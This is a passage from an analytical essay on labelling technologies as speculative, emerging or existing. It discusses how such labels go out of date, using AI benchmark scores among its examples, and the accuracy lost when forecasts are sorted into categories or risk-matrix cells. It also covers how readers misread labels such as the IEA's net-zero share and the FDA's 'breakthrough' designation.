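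Government lists of "critical and emerging technologies" usually include technologies mainly for their importance. The White House's 2024 list covers 18 areas that may matter to national security, including semiconductors and gas turbine engines, which companies have sold for decades. These areas can contain emerging designs, but being listed doesn't make jet engines as a whole an emerging technology.

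### What moves a technology to another tier

The evidence that should move a technology to another tier depends on how the tiers are defined. If "speculative" means untested, one convincing experiment is enough to make a technology emerging. Under the five-attribute definition of an emerging technology, it would also need a growing community and some agreement about design. Moving from emerging to existing takes sales or users, unless the author considers a working prototype enough.

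Wintle and colleagues distinguish a first search for new issues from later scans for signs that an issue is or is not emerging. Without the later scans, an item stays wherever the first panel put it. Researchers can also remove items during these scans, whereas many one-off lists never drop any.

Favaro and colleagues asked 30 experts to rate the readiness levels of 12 military technologies in the United States, Russia and China for 2021, 2030 and 2040. They grouped levels 1–3 as research, 4–6 as development and 7–9 as deployment. On average, the experts expected all 12 technologies to be ready for deployment in all three countries by 2040. The 2021 ratings describe the present and the later ones are forecasts, but both use the same nine levels, so a reader who sees "level 8" in a chart has to check the year to know whether anyone has built the system.

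The experts rated the technologies from their own knowledge, without examining test records as a formal assessment team would. Some military programs are also secret, so the ratings for Russia and China may be little more than educated guesses.

### Two hard cases

Broad names make tiers hard to assign, as they do readiness levels. Rotolo and colleagues warn that labels such as "nanotechnology" and "synthetic biology" group together technologies that differ in difficulty and have different users.

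Splitting a field into separate entries helps, but it is hard to know how finely to split it. Favaro and colleagues divide AI into four military uses and quantum technology into two. One of the quantum entries covers both quantum key distribution, a way to exchange encryption keys securely, and quantum computers that could break today's encryption. When the study came out in 2022, companies had been selling key distribution equipment for years, but no quantum computer could break the encryption in common use.

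A proven method put to a new use is even harder to classify. Scientists first used wireless technology in laboratories to measure electromagnetic waves. It later carried telegraph signals to places that wires couldn't reach, such as lighthouses, then voices, and eventually data over Wi-Fi. Rotolo and colleagues treat each move as radically novel in its new field, although the underlying technology was old. Smartphones also needed no major scientific advance, because their makers combined mostly existing parts with a new kind of interface.

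An author could therefore call Wi-Fi existing because radio worked, emerging because it was a new use with few customers or, before anyone had tried it, speculative. As with readiness levels, the tier should describe the new use, but relevant evidence from earlier uses still counts. Engineers who started on Wi-Fi already knew that radio waves travel through walls. An assessor who ignored that record would have been too pessimistic, but it didn't settle the main technical risk, which was that many computers in one building might not be able to share the same frequencies cheaply.

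### How labels expire

A tier describes a technology on a particular date, and how long it stays accurate depends on how fast the field moves. About 40% of the IEA's pre-commercial energy technologies moved up at least one broad stage in five years. At a steady rate, about 10% of the labels that were still accurate would go out of date each year, leaving about 36% accurate after ten years.

The evidence behind a list of technologies can be old by the time the list is published. The TechEthos team chose its technologies between January and October 2021, relied mainly on reports from the previous two years, and submitted its review in February 2022. Some of the evidence could have been three years old by then, which matters little for climate engineering but more for software. Favaro and colleagues collected ratings for AI in information warfare in the autumn of 2021 and published them in September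 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

ARC-AGI-3, a test for AI models, shows how quickly a maturity label can become outdated. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every game, but the best AI model scored 0.50%.

For each level of a game, the basic score is:

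score = (moves a typical successful person needed / moves the model needed)²

A model that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25% on a level. The testers stop a model once it has used five times as many moves, so any level it completes earns at least 4%. The best model's total of 0.50% therefore means that it failed most of the levels. In March 2026, "speculative" would have been a fair label for an AI model that learns unfamiliar games as efficiently as people, at least in the sense that nobody had demonstrated one.

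The scores then rose quickly. The table combines figures from the foundation's March paper, ARC Prize's *Results* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 70.3% is an ARC Prize figure that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
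| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figures are presumably from the standard setup, since ARC Prize announced only in September that it would report results for both the standard and adapted setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the record of long games. The rise from 7.78% in July to 99.9% in September therefore reflects both a better model and better memory. On the standard setup alone, the score rose from 7.78% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

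The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses this gap. A harness is the software around a model, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can learn whatever people can. The criticism is fair if the claim is about what the model can do with minimal help. The adapted setup is better evidence of what customers could get from the model, since they can use the developer's own memory tools.

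Even the 70.3% score is hard to place in a tier. A model could get it by finishing every level with about 19% more moves than the human baseline, which would be close to human performance. It could also get it by matching the baseline on most levels and failing the others, which would show a real gap.

ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even after learning to solve the games. In September, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels using the adapted setup. ARC Prize doesn't claim the model is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. "Existing" is now a reasonable label for AI that learns small puzzle games efficiently, but the result doesn't show which tier fits AI that can learn any job.

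The foundation's original claim that models scored below 1% "as of March 2026" remains true because it includes a date. Anyone who assigns a tier can likewise record the date, the exact use and the test conditions. Because the field changes quickly, a date for the next check would also help.

### Forecasts that were too slow

A tier can also be wrong from the start if the expectations behind it are wrong. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026,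 but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd's own forecast was also too low. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more favorable picture of forecasters over a shorter period. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But forecasters expected 62% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and models scored 82%. Forecasters seem to have done reasonably well about a year ahead, though their largest error underestimated progress.

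Todd forecast 32% for 2026, but models had already scored higher in 2025. Either models passed his forecast a year early or he was predicting scores on a harder part of the test. FrontierMath has several tiers of difficulty, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest, for a model released in the same month as Todd's 94%. Forecasts, like maturity labels, need to specify the exact version of what they describe.

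These results are a reason to recheck "speculative" labels on AI often, but they don't show that such labels are too pessimistic in general. Favaro and colleagues cite a review of 1990s military forecasts about 2020, which found the forecasts fairly accurate overall, but more accurate for physical technologies than for those that gather and process information. Fusion's target dates have slipped, so moving every forecast earlier to correct for errors like Todd's would have made the fusion forecasts worse.

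### Emerging for decades

Some technologies are called emerging for so long that the label stops being informative. In 1985, a US fighter aircraft launched a missile that destroyed a satellite in orbit. Thirty-seven years later, Favaro and colleagues included anti-satellite weapons among their 12 emerging technologies. This fit their definition, because few countries have such weapons and nobody uses them widely. If governments continue to hold them in reserve, anti-satellite weapons could be classed as emerging indefinitely.

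A missile like the one from 1985 would get a different label under the five-attribute definition because it is no longer novel. The definition might still fit newer designs, such as satellites that approach and disable other satellites.

A name can also stay on lists of emerging technologies while the technology it refers to changes. The "intelligent agents" on Linden and Fenn's 2003 list did not use large language models, unlike the AI agents that Gartner put at the peak of its hype cycle in 2025. Counting this as 22 years of failure to mature would treat two different technologies as one.

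## What is lost when forecasts are sorted into a few categories

Even a tier with a clear definition and a recent date covers a range of probabilities. Sorting estimates into tiers makes long lists easier to read, but readers can't recover the original numbers. Measuring this loss of information requires a way to score forecasts.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

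Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

When a calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability of p, the score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, for an average of p × (1 − p).

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives one technology a 5% chance of reaching the market within ten years and another a 35% chance. An editor who wants simple categories reports both as 20%.

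| Chance of arrival | Expected score with the precise forecast | Expected score when reported as 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.07 |
| 35% | 0.2275 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.1375 | 0.16 |

Replacing each forecast with the category's average of 20% adds 0.0225 to the average score. This is the variance within the category, because each forecast lies 15 percentage points from that average and 0.15² = 0.0225. The 20% forecast is still perfectly calibrated, since one in five such technologies will arrive, so a calibration check would not detect the loss.

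Replacing any group of calibrated forecasts with their average raises the expected Brier score by the variance of the forecasts in the group. Wide categories lose the most accuracy. If the forecasts are evenly spread, doubling the width of a category quadruples the variance. A category 50 percentage points wide then adds about 0.021 to the score, and one 14 points wide adds less than 0.002.

### What the lost detail costs a decision

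An extra 0.0225 means little to someone who has to act. Suppose that either technology would cause harm of 100 if it arrived and nobody had prepared, and that protection costs 15 and prevents all the harm. Without protection, the expected harm is 100 times the probability of arrival, so protection is worth buying when that probability is above 15%.

An official who sees only "20%" for each technology pays 15 to protect against each. An official with the precise forecasts pays 15 to protect against the likelier one and accepts an expected loss of 5 on the other. Sorting the forecasts into categories therefore raises the average cost per technology from 10 to 15.

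How much coarsening costs depends on the price of protection, which sets the threshold for acting.

| Price of protection | Average cost using 20% for both | Average cost using 5% and 35% | Cost of coarsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 20 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

At a price of 3, both forecasts are above the threshold and the official protects against both technologies. At a price of 40, both are below it and the official does nothing. The lost detail would not change either decision, because the whole category lies on one side of the threshold. An organization that makes only one kind of decision could therefore use two labels, with the boundary at its own threshold, and lose nothing. Readers of a published list have different thresholds, so no single boundary suits all of them.

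When probabilities are small, the Brier score can badly understate how much grouping forecasts harms decisions. For example, if two technologies have a 0.1% and a 3.9% chance of causing a harm of 1,000, and protecting against each costs 10, protection is worthwhile only when the chance is above 1%. Reporting both chances as 2% adds less than 0.0004 to the Brier score, but it raises the average expected cost from 5.5 to 10 because it leads to protection against both.

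### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

The arithmetic depends on forecasters being able to tell 5% from 35%, and perhaps they can't. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using records from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The records cover 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. A typical question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

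Friedman and colleagues scored the original percentages, rounded each one to the midpoint of its category, and scored them again. With three categories, for instance, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The researchers chose numbers of categories that match how intelligence analysts express uncertainty. Phrases such as "we judge" amount to two categories, since they imply only that something is more likely than not. Low, moderate and high confidence make three, and the intelligence agencies' official lists of probability words have seven.

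The table shows the average increase in the Brier score across questions, using equal categories.

| Forecasters | Original score | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

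The best forecasters lost the most, because their exact numbers contained the most information. Their percentage losses are also inflated because they are measured against very small scores. A calibrated forecast of 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and rounding it to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two categories, raises the score almost sevenfold, to 0.0675. The superforecasters' median losses were much smaller, at 10%, 55% and 142% for seven, three and two categories.

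Sorting forecasts into seven categories caused a modest loss for most people. Across the whole group, the median loss of 1.2% was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the average loss of 1.9% was not. The loss also depended on where the boundaries were. The current official scale has seven categories too, but those at the ends are narrower, with "remote" covering only 1% to 5%. On that scale, the superforecasters' average loss fell from 40.4% to 6.1%.

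Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of categories that did no detectable harm to each person's forecasts. The average superforecaster needed 11.3. One of their regressions implies about 3.5 for the average forecaster who was not a superforecaster, which suggests that a seven-step scale is fine enough to capture what many individuals know. But 3.5 is probably too low, because small losses are hard to detect in the records of people who made few forecasts. Practice, teamwork and an hour of training were associated with finer distinctions, but education and numeracy made no detectable difference.

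Coarsening occasionally helped. Overconfident people give probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, and rounding can move those probabilities back toward the middle. When Friedman and colleagues rounded the most extreme forecasts of the whole group, the median score improved by 0.5% under the Brier rule and by 7.5% under a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, objects to rounding as a test. Rounding can move a forecast towards the right answer by luck, and very heavy rounding sends everything to 50%, which flatters anyone who does worse than chance. niplav prefers to add random noise to the forecasts and see how much they can take before the score clearly worsens. By this measure the Good Judgment survey forecasts tolerated more noise than forecasts from the website Metaculus, so the Metaculus numbers contained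 slightly finer information. The cutoff for "clearly" is arbitrary, however, and niplav accepts that lucky and unlucky rounding cancel out in large data sets. The objection therefore does little damage to a study of this size.

### From months to decades

Forecasts in the tournament were made an average of 76 days before their questions closed, and none were made several years ahead. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for shorter and longer horizons within their data, but those data can't show how well anyone distinguishes a 20% from a 30% chance of fusion power by 2050.

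Forecasts made decades ahead are probably less precise than tournament forecasts. Tournament forecasters learned the answers within months and could adjust, but someone forecasting 30 years ahead may never see enough results to learn from. The organizers also wrote every question so that a judge could settle it, while "the arrival of fusion power" could mean any of several milestones.

If long-range forecasters resemble the untrained people who worked alone, sorting their forecasts into seven categories would lose almost no accuracy, while sorting them into two would lose about 15%. This is only a guess, but it suggests that three tiers are too few even for rather poor forecasters.

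Direct evidence is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a largely unsuccessful attempt to learn from old forecasting exercises. The forecasts were often too vague to judge and rarely came with numerical confidence levels, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare them with.

A newer test began in 2022, when 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have since resolved.

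| Question | Superforecasters | Subject experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance | It happened, in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

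The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on all three questions. Their forecasts were closer to the outcome on AI and further off on climate technology, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a program that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat the program either.

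Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with people's views about risks up to 2100, so a good record over three years is weak evidence about who is right on longer-term questions.

Rounding a forecast to a category can improve a bad estimate. In the Olympiad forecast, rounding 2.3% to about 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal categories, would have improved the superforecasters' score from 0.95 to 0.86. But if they had called the achievement "speculative" instead of giving a number, nobody could have measured how wrong they were.

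### Boundaries and mixed categories

If "speculative" ends at 35%, forecasts of 34% and 36% get different labels, while forecasts of 6% and 34% get the same one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example of how much a boundary can matter from car safety ratings, where moving a borderline case from the top level to the next one down can halve the effort of developing a product.

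That rating depends partly on how often drivers meet a dangerous situation. The guidance separates situations that occur "a few times per year" for most drivers from those that occur once a month or more for an average driver. An engineer could defend either category for something that happens every six weeks, and the choice might decide the budget.

Categories also hide how sure a forecaster is. Someone who expects a technology between 2030 and 2060 and someone who is confident it will arrive in 2044 or 2045 might both choose "emerging". The first forecast spans several tiers, but the forecaster has to choose one.

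Fixed categories can also fill up. The EU graded the energy efficiency of appliances from A to G until better products crowded the top grade. Regulators added A+, A++ and A+++, then planned to return to A to G with new boundaries from 2020. Krisper points out that a label giving power use in watts would not have needed the change.

### Reversed rankings in risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with categories of probability on one side and categories of severity on the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Sorting future technologies into categories of likelihood and impact uses the same method, which can rank them in the wrong order.

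The risk analyst Tony Cox published the best-known critique in 2008. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out his simplest example, a grid with two categories on each side. Risk is frequency times severity, and worse events are rarer:

frequency = z − severity

Suppose that both scales run from 0 to 1, that 0.5 divides low from high, and that z is 0.75.

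| Event | Severity | Frequency | Rating | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.14 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |

Event B is the most dangerous but has the lowest rating. With these numbers, every event in a medium cell has a smaller risk than every event in the low cell, so anyone who uses the ratings to compare them will always be wrong, while guessing at random would be right half the time. Lists of future technologies may well have this pattern, since authors tend to include improbable technologies mainly when their effects would be large.

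Coloring a risk matrix better can't remove the problem. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains that events of equal risk lie along a curve, because a rare, severe event can carry the same risk as a common, mild one. The matrix's cells have straight edges, so the curve must cut through them.

Cox set modest requirements, such as that every red item should be riskier than every green one and that a small change should not turn green straight into red. Only one coloring of a three-by-three grid meets them, with the corner for high probability and high severity in red, the whole low-probability row and low-severity column in green, and the rest in yellow. Many published matrices don't meet these requirements. JPT, an oil-industry magazine, reports that most of the papers in one review had colored their cells inconsistently.

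Even the consistent version of the matrix ranks some pairs of risks in the wrong order. If probability and severity are both scored from 0 to 1 and multiplied, a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome has a risk of 0.30 but lands in a green cell, while a 40% chance of an outcome with severity 0.4 has a risk of 0.16 but lands in a yellow one. An unlikely technology with extreme effects could therefore look safer than a likelier one with moderate effects, even though its risk is higher.

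Multiplying category numbers makes matters worse, for the same reason that averaging readiness levels does. In an example of Krisper's, a car leaks half a liter of oil a week and a plane leaks 100 liters every six months. On four-point scales the car scores 2 for amount and 3 for frequency, which makes 6, and the plane scores 4 and 1, which makes 4. The plane leaks 200 liters a year and the car 26. (Krisper puts the car at about 100 liters, which understates the error.)

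It is less clear how often risk matrices rank a smaller risk above a larger one in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues examined 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The severe infections were much rarer, which in theory made such reversals likely, yet every infection in the medium category carried more risk than every one in the low category. Reversals appeared only after the researchers added invented cases based on a curve fitted to the data. The low category covered a thousandfold range of risk, from 0.003 to 3. Vatanpour and colleagues recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them, which seems fair on this evidence.

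People also struggle to read risk matrices. Sutherland and Protopopescu, in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, report that members of the public got 7 of 18 comparisons right with a standard matrix. They got 11 right with a redesigned matrix whose cells grew larger as the risk increased. Colored cells made people favor actions that would move a risk into another color, and this effect was strongest among the most numerate people.

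Categories work better when they overlap in the right way, because separate categories can hide the total risk. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, compare two weather forecasts under a rule that issues a warning if any category has a probability of at least 10%. The first forecast gives 9% each to moderate, severe and extreme weather, so the total chance of bad weather is 27%, but it triggers no warning. The second gives 11% to moderate weather and 0% to the other two, and it triggers a warning.

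They propose asking for the chance of "moderate or worse", then "severe or worse", then "extreme", and tying each warning level to fixed probabilities. They also provide a scoring method that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. The same design would suit technology forecasts. Someone who gives a technology a 9% chance of arriving in each of three decades would report a 27% chance that it arrives by the end of the third.

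### The case against precise numbers

Many analysts avoid percentages because they think a percentage would overstate what they know. In an intelligence textbook quoted by Friedman and colleagues, Mark Lowenthal warned that numbers suggest "a degree of precision that does not exist". He asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, other than stronger conviction. This worry seems more serious for technologies that are decades away, because forecasters can't calculate the figure from past cases.

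Some forecasters do give more digits than their accuracy supports. niplav imagines one called Omar, who announces a 24.566% chance of a missile test, although events he puts at 5% happen as often as events he puts at 15%. Most of his digits are noise, and they make his work look more careful than it is.

A forecaster's record can show how much of the precision in their forecasts is meaningful. If the forecaster is calibrated, about 70 of every 100 events given a 70% chance will happen, compared with about 60 of every 100 given a 60% chance. Friedman and colleagues found that such differences were informative in a field with few reliable models. Replacing the number with a vague label leaves the forecaster just as uncertain and makes readers guess the probability.

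A 20% forecast based on years of data looks the same as one based on a hunch, and rounding doesn't fix this. A forecaster can add a range, such as "20% now, but probably between 5% and 40% after next year's tests". Someone who has to decide today should still use the 20%. But if protection is worth buying when the probability is above 15%, the tests could change the decision, so waiting might be worthwhile. If the range were 18% to 22%, the tests would be unlikely to change the decision, and there would be little point in waiting.

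### Forecasts of arrival dates

For technologies, the most useful form is often a full set of probabilities for different dates. The numbers here are invented.

| Technology arrives by the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 2% |
| 2035 | 10% |
| 2045 | 35% |
| 2060 | 60% |

The remaining 40% is the probability that the technology arrives later or never. A company planning for 2035 and a government planning for 2060 can each find the figure they need, whereas with a tier, both would see the same label. A single expected date would also leave out the 40%.

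Planners can build such a table from ranges. They estimate the shortest and longest plausible time for each remaining task, and a computer draws a random duration for each, adds them up, and repeats this thousands of times. Krisper recommends this technique, Monte Carlo simulation, instead of risk matrices. The results are only as good as the ranges, and, as with the warhead forecasts, the spread of dates will be too narrow if delays tend to occur together.

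Where a technology has a long record of costs or performance, statistical models can supply the probabilities. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* brings together a decade of work on such models at Oxford, and his group has published a method for estimating a range of likely future costs from past cost curves. Simple trends performed strongly in the 2022 tournament, which is a reason to take this approach seriously. The approach can't do much for fusion power, which has no sales and so no price record.

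Friedman and colleagues suggest keeping the words and adding numbers. An entry for fusion might read "readiness level 3, with a 25% chance that a plant sells electricity to a public grid before 2036" (again, an invented probability). If a machine then passes the test for level 4, the level changes at once, and the forecaster has to work out separately how much to change the 25%.

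## How readers turn a label into a belief

A reader who sees "readiness level 3, with a 25% chance by 2036" can use the number directly. Most readers get only the label and have to estimate the probability themselves, often after someone else has reworded the label. An IEA statistic was reworded several times in this way in the spring of 2021.

### From "not ready for market" to "not yet invented"

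The statistic concerns net zero, the point at which people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit. Popular Science's *John Kerry got slammed for a statement on carbon cutting tech* reports a 2020 IEA estimate that about 45% of the emission savings in 2050 would come from technologies that nobody had yet deployed commercially. In April 2021 Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, told a summit hosted by US President Joe Biden that about half of the savings would come from technologies "not yet ready for market" (IEA, *Executive Director Speech at the Leaders Summit on Climate*, 2021).

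John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, gave the same share in a BBC interview broadcast on May 16 and credited it to "scientists". News organizations then shortened what he had said. Canary Media (2021) traces the word "invented" to The Guardian's paraphrase, and a caption on the BBC's clip, *John Kerry*, also used it. The IEA didn't publish its full roadmap to net zero until May 18, so Kerry was presumably relying on Birol's speech or the 2020 estimate.

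| Date | Who | Share of cuts | How they described the technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | IEA | About 45% | Not "commercially deployed, even on a very limited basis" |
| April 2021 | Birol | About half | "Not yet ready for market" |
| May 16, 2021 | Kerry | 50% | "Technologies that we don't yet have" |
| May 2021 | The Guardian and the BBC, on Kerry | 50% | Not yet invented |
| May 18, 2021 | IEA roadmap | Almost half | "Only at the demonstration or prototype phase" |

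The activist Greta Thunberg posted the "invented" version and joked that she had spoken to Harry Potter about it. Axios' *John Kerry irks some activists, experts with climate tech claims* (2021) reports that the climate scientist Michael Mann complained of "pernicious technophilia". Jason Bordoff, who runs an energy research center at Columbia University, thought people were overreacting and that the remark would have been correct if Kerry had added "at commercial scale".

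The State Department then told Popular Science that Kerry was confident of meeting the 2030 goals with existing technology, and that the other half referred to technologies "not yet ready for market", the phrase Birol had used. Jesse Jenkins, an energy researcher at Princeton, pointed out that carbon capture and the other main candidates had already worked at pilot or commercial scale, and that the task was to make them cheap and mature.

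"Have" is ambiguous in the same way as "existing". Canary Media notes that solar panels had been around for years by the 1980s, but none yet produced power more cheaply than coal plants. The one-sentence versions of Kerry's statement also left out what he said moments later, that he would not join the pessimists who think "we are sitting around waiting for some new technology".

The rewording was only one reason for the anger. Some environmentalists worry that politicians use future inventions as an excuse to delay, and Zeke Hausfather of the Breakthrough Institute thought people were using the remark as a proxy for larger arguments about technology and growth. He also told Grist that the IEA's pathway relied less on certain immature technologies than many earlier models did. It used less than half as much carbon capture as the average in models for a 2018 UN climate report. "Half" made the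 pathway sound unusually reliant on unproven equipment, though its reliance was modest compared with those models.

Few people noticed that the IEA's share refers to the cuts in a single year, 2050, while Kerry spoke of the reductions needed to get there. If annual cuts rose steadily from 0 in 2020 to 100 in 2050, and the contribution of new technologies rose steadily from 0 in 2030 to 46 in 2050, those technologies would supply 46% of the cuts in 2050 but only about 31% of all the cuts over the 30 years.

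### Why the share fell to 35%

When the IEA updated its roadmap in 2023, the share of cuts from technologies not yet on the market had dropped from 46% to about 35%. The IEA linked this to rapid progress, such as the first announced commercial sodium-ion batteries, and in its executive summary also to the stronger market momentum of commercial technologies such as solar. If solar panels and electric cars account for 11 more percentage points of the cuts, the share from immature technologies falls from 46% to 35% even if none of them has improved. The drop therefore doesn't measure how many technologies matured.

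*The State of Energy Innovation 2025* (2025), the IEA's first annual review of the field, still put the share at around 35% but changed the description again. The 2023 description covered technologies that had not reached the market at commercial scale, while the 2025 one covered technologies that had not been demonstrated at that scale. A demonstrated product without customers fits only the first. The IEA was probably repeating the 2023 number in looser words, but a reader who compares the two could conclude that progress had stopped.

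Even the 35% figure applies to an older pathway. According to the IEA's *Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE)*, the agency revisited the scenario's design in 2025, updated the modelling in 2026, and now assumes a slightly slower transition.

In the Kerry episode, journalists and officials changed the meaning of a label, but nobody measured what the public came to believe. In cases like this, readers may mistake a technology's status for its probability of success, assume it will reach the next stage, or treat everything under one label as alike. The experimental evidence for these errors is uneven.

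### Reading a status as a probability

Readers disagree even about words that are meant to express a probability. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba, which became the Bay of Pigs landing. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in their study of rounding that the reviewers privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their report to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success". Its author, Brigadier General David Gray, expected readers to understand "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase to mean that the odds were favorable.

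Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, had run into the same problem ten years earlier. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) he describes an intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they'd had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

These are anecdotes, but larger studies have found similar effects. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested how 25 samples in 24 countries understood such terms. Readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their readings closer to the official meaning, and the pattern held across 17 languages.

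The position of the numbers also matters. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the official probability words of US intelligence agencies. With the words alone, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. With the numerical range in brackets after each word, the match rose to 66%. A link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, made no substantial difference. This suggests that readers may misinterpret readiness levels, whose definitions are usually in a separate handbook.

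An alternative is to change the definitions to fit the readers. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* describes a way to derive the numerical ranges from how people already use the words, and readers understood the resulting vocabularies better than the official ones.

All these studies compared readers' answers with an intended probability. Labels such as "Level 6" and "emerging" have no intended probability, so readers presumably disagree about them at least as much, though this is an inference.

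The closest thing to a direct test concerns medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can designate a drug a "breakthrough" if preliminary evidence suggests that it may be a substantial improvement on existing treatments. In everyday speech, the word implies a highly significant or definitive advance, according to Medical Xpress' *Word 'breakthrough' dramatically affects perceptions of a new drug's effectiveness* (2015). So a label that officially describes promising early evidence sounds like a description of how well the drug works.

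Krishnamurti and colleagues (2015), in *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language*, measured how much this matters. They recruited 597 Americans online, with a mean age of 36, and randomly gave each of them one of five descriptions of a drug, which AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* lists:

- the facts alone, which met the FDA's criteria without using its term
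- the facts plus the word "promising"
- the facts plus the word "breakthrough"
- "breakthrough" with the explanation from official drug labels, that continued approval "may be contingent" on further evidence
- "breakthrough" with a firmer explanation, that approval "is contingent" on it

Both "promising" and "breakthrough" increased people's belief in the drug's effectiveness. The most serious mistake was to believe that the drug was "proven to save lives". According to LabMedica, 31% of people who read "breakthrough" without an explanation made this mistake, compared with 16% of those given the tentative explanation and 10% of those given the firm one.

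The first drop was 15 percentage points, give or take about 11, with about 120 people per description. The explanation almost certainly helped, but how much is uncertain. The further difference between "may be" and "is" could easily be chance.

Participants also chose between two drugs for a potentially deadly condition, and 92% chose the one called a "breakthrough" over the one described as meeting the breakthrough criteria. This result is harder to interpret because someone could reasonably suspect that a drug that meets the criteria but lacks the label has a hidden fault. Preferring the labeled drug is therefore not necessarily a misunderstanding.

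The doctors Joseph Ross and Rita Redberg argued in an editorial that Congress and the FDA should abandon terms such as "breakthrough". The FDA replied that it writes its statements to be factual, according to Fierce Pharma. Even if its statements are factual, the editorial may still have a point, since a correct use of "breakthrough" left nearly a third of readers with a false belief.

The trial shows that people can mistake a status for a result, at least when its name is flattering. "Level 6" sounds more neutral and may mislead less, and "Emerging" is probably somewhere in between.

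### Reading a stage as a promise of the next one

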